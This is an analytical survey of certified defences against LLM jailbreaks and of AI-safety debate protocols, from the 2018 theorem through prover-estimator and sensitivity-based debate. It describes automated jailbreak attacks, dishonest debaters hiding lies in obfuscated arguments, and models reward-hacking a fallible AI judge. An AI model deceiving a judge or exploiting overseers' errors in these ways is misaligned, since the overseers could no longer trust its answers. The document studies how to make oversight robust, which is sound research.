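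The paper's best-known figure, a drop in attack success from 84.2% to 1.2%, was measured and doesn't depend on the theorem. It compares an undefended Llama 3 model with the 70% configuration under one automated attack. The success rates of two other attacks fell to 0.8% and 1.5%. This is good evidence that CSS stops those attacks, but the certificate can't explain the drop, because it certifies nothing at 70% and the first attack lengthens the prompt, which puts it outside the class of attacks the certificate covers. Some of the improvement may also come from fine-tuning on harmful requests. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM reduced the first attack's success rate to 3.5%.

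### From one turn to the next

An attacker who fails with one message can send another. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) presents a certificate for whole conversations. It represents the conversation so far as a state, either safe or unsafe. At each turn, the attacker sees the state and may send any message within a few character edits of a reference message (five in the main tests).

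Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe states and permitted messages, that the next state is also safe. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. Even if p is 95%, this lower bound falls to about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

Liu and colleagues hope to improve on this with an assumption that links one turn to the next, called (α, β)-safety persistence. It requires that from every safe state, whatever permitted message the attacker sends, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and at least 1 − α times as far from the unsafe region as the current one. Because the assumption applies again whenever a turn ends in a safe state, a conversation that starts safe stays safe for k turns with probability at least β^k.

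Under their definitions, β can't be greater than p, because staying safe while keeping some distance can't be more likely than staying safe. So β^k is at most p^k, and the improvement they claim whenever β is greater than p can't occur. They nevertheless report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78 for Llama 2, probably because they estimate β from about 100 sampled pairs of states and messages in each group of similar conversations. This measures how often safety persists on average, whereas the assumption concerns the worst state and message. If one permitted message in a thousand always broke the model, 100 random samples would miss it 90% of the time.

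Their full method also certifies the groups of similar conversations separately. The bounds are still low, at 36% over five turns and 2% over twenty for Llama 2, and 55% over five turns for GPT-4o. In tests with scripted conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request, Llama 2 stayed safe for five turns 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the bound, but they also say that such attacks are outside the class the certificate covers, so a safety rate above the bound in these tests doesn't test the theorem.

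### Checking whether an input is covered

CSS has the class that is easiest to check, because anyone who has both the original prompt and the altered one can line them up and count the replaced tokens. A developer can do this for a test set, but a deployed service receives only the altered prompt. The service can certify its answer to that prompt, but the certificate covers the prompt's neighbours and not the unknown original. If the prompt is a successful jailbreak, the certificate shows only that the model would comply with similar prompts too.

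With the multi-turn certificate, a tester can count the edits if the reference messages are on record. A real user's message has no reference to compare it with. No one can confirm persistence from a transcript either, because persistence concerns every safe state the conversation might have reached and every message the attacker might have sent.

SmoothLLM's original class is the hardest to check, because confirming that a 100-character suffix is k-unstable means trying nearly every string of that length, about 10^200 strings for a 100-character alphabet. The (k, ε) version is more practical, because a tester can make random edits and count how often the attack still works. But the tester must already know that the prompt is an attack and where its suffix begins, and a service that knew this could refuse the prompt.

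## Debate when the debaters' computation is unlimited, and when it is not

Certificates for language models limit how many characters or tokens an attacker may change. Theorems about AI debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, cover any strategy a dishonest debater might use, but they hold only under assumptions about the honest debater and the judge.

### The debate game

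In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning, so the game is zero-sum.

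In one example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination or argument, because the debaters pick out the line of argument that matters. This depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

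### The 2018 theorem

For the theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The more statements the debaters make, the harder the problems this judge can decide. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

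| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| One each | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone, and NP contains those whose solutions the judge can check. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. By the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play by the debaters leads to the correct answer. The proof is two sentences long because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form shown in the last row.

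Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a huge computation. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2^200 and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 200 rounds, a single number is left. The judge only has to do some subtraction and a quick test of whether that number is prime. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob cannot win.

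The debaters have much more to do. Alice needs the exact total, and Bob needs the true count for at least one half to know where Alice went wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^30 here.

### Who the theorem covers

Written in the general form of a worst-case guarantee, the theorem is:

> There is an honest strategy such that, for all dishonest strategies, the judge reaches the correct verdict.

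The comparison class contains every function from the debate so far to a next statement, including functions that no computer could evaluate in the lifetime of the universe. However, the honest strategy comes from the same unlimited set.

Allowing unlimited opponents makes a theorem's guarantee safer if the honest debater stays the same, because adding opponents to a class can only make a guarantee harder to satisfy. Here both debaters become unlimited together, and giving the honest debater more strategies makes the theorem easier to prove. A real honest debater would be a trained model with limited computation, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such a model, even against a weak opponent.

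In Go, too, the outcome of a game shows which side had the winning position if both sides play perfectly, but between real players it may only show who plays better. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, "she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute", and they suggest using the same network for both debaters. They also call the complexity results "analogies only" and list the behaviour of nearly optimal debaters as an open question.

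In the theorem, the judge is also chosen to suit each problem, whereas in practice the judge is a person who may not be suitable.

Their one experiment used debaters with equal and limited computation. The judge was a network trained to recognize handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then chose the pixels, three each, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had named in advance. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and each game lasted only six moves, so the honest debater never faced an argument too long to search.

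### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how a dishonest debater can beat an equally capable honest one. The dishonest debater builds a long argument containing an error that neither of them can find.

Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes, such as RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Both debaters know N is composite, because fast tests can show this without revealing the factors. But Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of N.

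At most two of these claims are false. Bob knows that Alice is lying, but he would have to find a factor to say where, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers this large. If he challenges an interval at random, he has at most a two in a million chance of picking a false claim. Each interval is also far too long to check number by number, so the debate has to continue with smaller intervals, and Bob has to guess again every time. The debate will almost certainly end with the judge checking a few numbers that really aren't factors, so Alice wins.

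*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which presents the example in this form, points out that the lie is easy to produce. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either. The 2018 theorem is still true, because an unlimited Bob would factor N and point to the right interval.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble. Bob can present a proof that his test for composite numbers works, and explain that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one shouldn't count against him. But Alice can reply that Bob's proof contains an error too, and that she doesn't know where. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one.

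They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can split each claim again using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. If Bob can't settle any of the uncertain statements, he has one chance in 1,024 of ending up at the false claim.

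The problem first came up in debates between people. Barnes and Christiano's team held debates about physics questions, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers could construct dishonest arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every step. Honest arguments weren't obviously different from dishonest ones. One honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it was worked out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to side with the honest debater.

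This is good evidence that skilled people can write such arguments when they try. It is weaker evidence that other experts would miss the flaws, because the team hadn't tested this systematically, and it doesn't show how often trained models would use the tactic.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a written proof that a fast checker, which may use randomness, can verify. Judges can therefore no longer rely on the exponentially large arguments that made PSPACE attractive.

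Bob could try to remedy this by setting a trap. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If this copy also claims that no interval contains a factor, Bob reveals a factor. The trap requires Bob to generate problems that he can solve and that Alice can't tell apart from the original. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a problem based on a cryptographic hash function for which this is infeasible. A reader of the post also objected that Alice might answer "I don't know".

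### An honest debater with limited computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave up some of the problems in PSPACE in return for an honest debater that someone could build. Their debates concern a computation of T steps, some of which are questions of human judgment. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which someone has to judge whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. The simplest protocol has three steps:

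1. Alice writes out the whole computation, predicting the human's answer wherever the plan calls for a judgment.
2. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question.

If every step is right, no challenge can succeed. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation. Alice can't hide an error where neither debater can find it, because Bob can check each step himself.

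The formal definition has two conditions. Completeness requires honest Alice to win with probability at least c against every opponent when her claim is true. Soundness requires that no opponent can beat honest Bob with probability above s when the claim is false. The threshold c is above one half and s is below it; in the simplest protocol they are 1 and 0. The opponents may use unlimited time, as in 2018, but the honest debaters need only about T log T steps. This is a much better guarantee for a real system, because the limits apply to the side the developer has to build.

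People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version treats each judgment as random. For each one, Alice predicts the probability of a "yes". The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither can rig it, and use it to pick the answer. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by asking people repeatedly. In this version c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between them.

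The number of human judgments now depends on a quantity K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is. If the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ.

| Theorem | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Problems covered | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited | Unlimited | PSPACE | None (the judge is a program) |
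| 2023, fixed answers | About T log T steps | Unlimited | Computations that people could check in full | Constant |
| 2023, random answers | About K²T log T steps | Unlimited | The same, with sensitivity K | Proportional to K² |

A count proportional to K² saves work only if K is small. Suppose a conclusion requires a "yes" on each of 1,000 judgments, and each "yes" is almost certain. K is then about 1,000 and K² is about a million, so asking all 1,000 questions directly would take less work. The constant is also large. As written, the protocol has the judge sample a disputed judgment about 20 million times when K is 1. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this number (a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants), but "constant" here means only that the number doesn't grow with T.

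Besides having enough computing time, the honest debater must be able to predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that assuming this ability "may attribute too much power to these systems". When the task is to find a solution, such as a plan, the theorem assumes the honest debater already has one and covers only the argument that the solution is correct.

### Problems the efficient version loses

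The biggest restriction is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could, in principle, check from beginning to end. No known method of counting primes produces such an argument of manageable length, so the example that illustrated the 2018 theorem is one of the problems this restriction excludes.

Debate may also fail to settle more practical questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that writes a large change to a piece of software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The system would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model may also rely on shortcuts learned from an enormous amount of data. Justifying these to a person could take an argument as long as the data, even if the model needs only a moment to reach the answer.

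Recursion would shorten the argument Alice has to write. Suppose the model's own reasoning has 10,000 steps, and each takes 10,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, so the full argument has 100 million steps. If Alice wrote out the model's reasoning and then expanded only the step that Bob challenged, she would write 20,000 steps. But the larger steps can include claims that neither debater can settle, such as whether an interval contains a factor, and then Alice can hide her error again. Prover-estimator debate and a 2026 protocol based on sensitivity can handle some of these problems.

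### The judge as an oracle

All of these theorems treat the judge as a fixed rule that answers whatever question it receives. The 2023 version calls human judgment an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment this way.

Theorists added a second debater because classic results on checking a single untrusted computer require a precise description of the whole computation, and nobody can write one for human judgment. When part of the computation is a black box, or oracle, those results fail in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one AI system can be enough if the final answer would stay the same when a small share, ε, of the oracle's answers changed. In the paper's most efficient protocol for this case, the checker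 asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, but the guarantee covers only cheaters limited to polynomial time.

An oracle can't be wrong, because its answers define what counts as correct. If people mistake a flawed study for a sound one, honest Alice predicts that they will call it sound, and the debate reaches the conclusion they would have reached by judging every step themselves. So the theorems show that debate lets a little human judgment replace a huge amount of it, but not that the judgment is good.

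The judge's errors matter most when a debater can choose the argument. Suppose people are wrong about one question in a thousand. A dishonest Alice can search for an argument whose only false step is one that people wrongly accept. Bob can't refute it, because the judge will rule that the step is fine. So a judge who is right on 99.9% of ordinary questions can still be wrong in every debate of this kind.

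*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation made of a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits of the debate. Twenty of these identify the operation that Bob disputes, and three give its claimed inputs and output. Because the judge reads so little, there is less room to correct mistakes, and misreading a single bit can reverse the verdict.

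### When the judge makes mistakes

Random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones, such as a bias that most people share. The 2023 theorem already allows for random answers, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) expects random errors to "wash out over the course of training". Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, lists debate as robust to noisy judgments, but adds that its guarantees rely on "a correct and unbiased human judge". Asking more people doesn't remove a shared bias, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the problem of systematic mistakes open in 2023.

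*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a partial solution. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore choose up to that share of questions and change the answers however he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. The post leaves open what happens when their computation is limited, so its solution relies on the assumption of unlimited computation that the 2023 theorem had removed.

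It is also unclear which questions the share should be measured over. People might be wrong about only one in a million of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters might learn to ask mostly those questions. A reader raised the opposite problem, that all the questions relevant to one dispute may make up less than a share ε of the total. Bob can then rewrite every one of them and beat an Alice who is right.

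Experiments with AI judges give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers gave some AI judges well-grounded beliefs and others mistaken ones, then had them follow debates in groups. The well-grounded judges became 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate, and the mistaken ones became 1.7 to 12.6 points less accurate. Debate reinforced these judges' systematic errors, though according to the title it does help people correct their judgments.

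Debate looks more useful as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models learned mathematics from the verdicts of a fallible AI judge. When a single model trained directly on these verdicts, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this effect. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* likewise found that adding rounds of debate helped when a model had begun to exploit its judge's errors. In those tests, however, optimizing the critic in addition to the model that proposed answers made no measurable difference. A fixed critic provided most of the benefit, so the results show little about how the judge would perform against the worst opponent in the theorems.

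## Two recent debate protocols: who moves first, and whether every question is covered

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out her whole argument. Two newer protocols return to recursive debate, in which Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and the debate continues on one of them. Prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds on average over questions, with a Bob built for one particular Alice. A protocol from October 2026 has a guarantee that covers each question separately and uses the same Bob against every Alice.

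### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to say where an argument goes wrong. He only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice scores by showing that his estimates are off. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of their 2025 version. In the corrected version, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability produces an answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
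2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. They can depend on one another, so he can say that exactly one of two sub-claims is false without saying which.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns the marks into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
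5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it. After d levels of splitting, a human judges the last sub-claim directly.

For example, suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 30% and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the sub-claims then imply 90%, Alice earns 0.6 times the round's stake on average.

Bob can use probabilities to handle an obfuscated argument. In the simplest case, Alice splits a false claim into two sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 50% chance of being true, which is consistent with his low probability for the whole claim. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks, she can't tell whether 50% is too high or too low, so on average she earns nothing.

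### Stability

An honest Alice has a different problem, because Bob can split one large lie into small errors across many sub-claims. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be ρ-stable, which means that whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε, the implied probability of the whole claim is off by at most ρε.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the relevant papers support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. He can say that a random quarter of the supporting papers are wrong. His probability for each supporting paper is then off by 25 percentage points, and his probability for the whole claim is off by 100 points, so ρ is 4.

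If only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, Bob can say that one unknown paper among the 50 is wrong. He is then off by 2 points on each of the 50 papers but by 100 points on the claim, so ρ is 50. If an argument has 1,000 steps and fails when any one of them fails, its ρ is 1,000.

The 2025 version required errors to shrink from one level to the next. The corrected version lets them grow by a factor of up to ρ, and compensates by multiplying the stakes by ρ in each round. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the opening reward is 1/256, the next three stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human's verdict has a stake of 1.

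If Bob is completely wrong about the original question, he can stay consistent only by being off by at least 1/4 on some sub-claim, then 1/16 at the next level and 1/64 at the last. An honest Alice who knows the right answers always picks his worst estimate. Bob then loses at least 1/64 from the human's verdict, four times the most he could have saved by lying at the start. Switching to the truth earlier doesn't help him, because he also loses at least 1/64 for being inconsistent.

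### The two halves of the theorem

The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, concerns a class of provers, 𝒜, such as all networks of a certain design and size. The theorem has a completeness half, about an honest Alice, and a soundness half, about an honest Bob. In the table, c is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. γ is an upper bound on both the share of questions without a stable argument and the share where Alice doesn't know all the answers.

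| | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Order | There is one Alice who succeeds against every Bob | For each Alice, there is a Bob who succeeds |
| Limits on the opponent | None; Bob can be of any size | Alice must belong to 𝒜 |
| Questions | Each one, except for a share of at most 2γ | The average over a distribution of questions |
| Needs stability | Yes | No |
| Alice's expected payoff | At least 1/ρ^(d+1) | At most c/ρ^(d+1) + η |

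Bob "wins" only in the sense that Alice would earn more by being right. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and η = 0.1/256, an Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.9/256, while an honest Alice can secure 1/256 on the questions that completeness covers. But the bound allows an Alice who is right 95% of the time to earn up to 1.05/256, so the theorem doesn't show that she would gain by correcting her remaining errors.

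Theorem 6.2 turns this into a statement about training. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and the other player responds to it. If η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can give, then at every approximate equilibrium she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. An ε of 0.1 guarantees only that she answers more than half the questions correctly, and guaranteeing 95% requires an ε of 0.01.

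### Why the order matters

The theorem's soundness claim allows each Alice in 𝒜 to need a different Bob, just as each move in rock-paper-scissors needs a different reply. The claim would be much stronger with "for each" and "there is" swapped, so that one Bob succeeded against every Alice. A developer could then train that Bob once and use him to oversee any prover in the class.

The proof needs this order because it builds Bob by playing a fixed Alice against herself. Wherever she can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them, until she can no longer do so by more than a small margin. If Alice then changes how she splits claims, Bob faces different sub-claims, and his probabilities may be easy for her to exploit. (The minimax theorem might allow the swap for a Bob who picks at random among many estimators, but it would need a soundness bound for every random mixture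 of provers.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. If a developer freezes Bob while Alice keeps learning, Bob is in the same position as the frozen KataGo, which lost to an opponent trained specifically against it.

Soundness also averages over questions. Alice may gain by lying on some of them, as long as Bob's estimates keep her total payoff low, so the theorem doesn't rule out rare but harmful lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not prove the judge is always able to tell which debater is correct".

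### What "comparable" computation means

The paper describes Bob's computation as comparable to Alice's. More exactly, the size of the circuit that computes his strategy is at most of order

> q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each gate of the circuit may call Alice's own strategy. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and an ε of 0.1, η is 0.1/4⁴ and 1/η² is about 6.6 million. For the 95% guarantee, 1/η² is about 655 million.

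The other factors can be larger still. A bare majority of seven sub-claims has a ρ of 4, and for q = 7 the factor q · 2^(3q) is about 15 million. Multiplying this by d² and the 6.6 million gives about 9 × 10^14, which must still be multiplied by n and an unstated constant. With 99 sub-claims, 2^(3q) alone is about 10^89. The factor 2^(3q) appears because Bob must assign a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims, so the theory keeps q fixed as problems grow.

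These numbers are the size of a bound in a proof. They don't estimate how large a working system would be, and a much smaller Bob may exist. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the problem of removing one of the factors or showing that the bound is tight.

Splitting each claim into seven sub-claims over three levels gives only 343 final sub-claims, which people could check one by one. The protocol is meant for much deeper trees. The number of final sub-claims grows as q^d, while Bob's bound grows roughly as ρ^(2d), so the bound grows more slowly only if q is larger than ρ². At ρ = 4, each claim must be split into more than 16 sub-claims.

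Finding Bob may be harder than running him. The proof's procedure for finding him needs the true answers at every step, which can take exponential time to compute. So the theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. UK AISI thinks an exponential-time construction is probably unavoidable in general. Ordinary training might still find a good Bob, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

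Bob also needs access to Alice's abilities. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the protocol, Irving wrote that the argument depends on some version of "B knows what A knows", and that it fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. A developer therefore can't expect this guarantee to hold if a smaller, trusted model plays Bob.

### True claims without stable arguments

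A dishonest Alice gains nothing by giving an unstable argument, because soundness doesn't depend on stability. But an honest Alice who knows that a claim is true may be unable to win if she has only unstable arguments for it.

Beth Barnes, whose team had run into obfuscated arguments in debates between people, objected that the 2025 version's definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs where every step has to be right. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. Barnes thought the difficulty had always been completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

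The corrected version admits such arguments, but an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff can be very small. With 1,000 essential steps at each of three levels, it is 1/1,000⁴, or one trillionth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

Even those arguments often contain an unstable step. For example, Alice may have to spell out what the question means before collecting evidence, and a mistake there can ruin the rest of the argument. UK AISI notes that the theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, including Bob, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

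Alice can sometimes make an argument stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote. But ten papers that rely on the same faulty dataset are only one piece of evidence, and the protocol doesn't check for independence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that if stability comes from voting, both the protocol's safety and its usefulness depend on the evidence being independent.

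### Testing an argument's sensitivity

The October 2026 protocol comes from Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen. It handles the same class of problems, but Bob gives no probabilities. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must imply what she said about the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
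3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it.

After d levels, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest sum of weights across all sub-claims that meets this condition.

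If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, overturning the majority takes 17 errors among the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, which is within a limit of 4. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error is enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1. The total of 50 exceeds the limit, so Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive and Alice loses.

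Bob can also use the weights to decide where to look. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he catches a lie about 26% of the time. Alice can make her argument look less sensitive by claiming 90 supporting papers instead, but then she is lying about at least 41 of them, and a random check catches a lie 46% of the time.

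In general, if Alice's current claim is false, the next one is also false with probability at least 1/ρ, unless she has already lost. Over d levels, she therefore loses with probability at least ρ^(−d) if her answer to the original question is wrong. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64 for a single run. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied, and if her answer is wrong, 293 runs give a 99% chance of at least one loss. That takes at most 293 human judgments, compared with 970,299 final sub-claims if every claim splits into 99.

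The quantifiers are now in the stronger order. A single procedure for Bob works against every Alice, however much computation she has, and on every question. An honest Alice likewise beats every Bob, as long as she has a sufficiently stable argument and knows the answers. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that an honest debater meets their goal whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

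Bob also no longer needs to know what Alice knows, because his procedure never uses his own opinion of a sub-claim. A fixed program could play his part, which makes the protocol resemble a spot check on a single AI system. Chen and colleagues had already designed such checks for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness implies limited sensitivity. But Chen and colleagues' protocol requires the whole computation to be laid out in advance, while in this one Alice can split claims as the debate proceeds.

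### What the protocol still assumes

The stronger guarantee applies only to questions with stable arguments. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is 1,000 times as sensitive as an argument that depends on one fact. If the agreed sensitivity limit is 4, an honest Alice loses as soon as she presents such a proof. Raising the limit to 1,000 would allow the proof, but it would reduce Bob's chance of catching a lie over three levels to one in a billion.

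The debaters also need a trustworthy rule for combining sub-claims. In the example, the rule is that a claim is true if most of the relevant papers support it. A dishonest Alice could list only the 99 papers that favour her side and describe each truthfully. The theorem excludes this trick by assuming that the rule rejects any split in which correct answers to the sub-claims could give a wrong answer to the claim. Li and colleagues require that people can easily check this, but for a large research literature, deciding which papers belong on the list may take much of the effort of judging the claim.

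The theorem also treats human judgment as an oracle, so it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Even random mistakes would be a problem, because a single loss is enough to classify Alice as dishonest. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. A developer could allow a few losses, but would then need more runs to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

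### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Their lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker, who sees the whole tree of sub-claims, may talk to Alice, and can consult human judgment m times. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who errs at most a share δ of the time needs

> m ≥ (1 − 2δ) · ρ^d.

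With ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 1%, this comes to at least 63 consultations. The protocol uses up to 293, although the two results grow the same way with ρ and d.

The proof uses a hypothetical second human whose answers differ from the first's on a few final sub-claims, chosen from those the checker is least likely to ask about. These differences are enough to reverse the answer to the original question. The checker can't tell the two humans apart unless it asks about one of these sub-claims. The argument requires each final sub-claim to involve a different question, because if they all involved the same one, the checker could settle them all by consulting the human once.

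Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound, even though its judge may ask a human only one question. Bob has to know the human's answers throughout the computation to find the step worth checking, and those answers also count as consultations under the bound.

A better protocol would have to drop one of the assumptions. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe human judgment completely enough to stop treating it as an oracle, but think a protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computation, which their bound doesn't account for.

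### Tests with trained models

Li and colleagues report no experiments. Guan and Hou ran the only direct test of either protocol, training language models for prover-estimator debate. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, came out in June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem.

Guan and Hou used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. They trained Bob to match the judge's verdicts on sub-claims and updated him five times as often as Alice, in line with the theory's requirement that Alice commit first.

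Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice offered sub-claims that had little connection to the original claim, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the theory, but they call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale". Their evidence for the second claim is weak. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days, and the debate trees were shallow. They say in the abstract that the models learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses, yet Alice's policy hardly changed during training. The experiment shows that small models are hard to train this way. It included no obfuscated arguments, so it leaves open whether the protocol stops the lies it was designed to stop.

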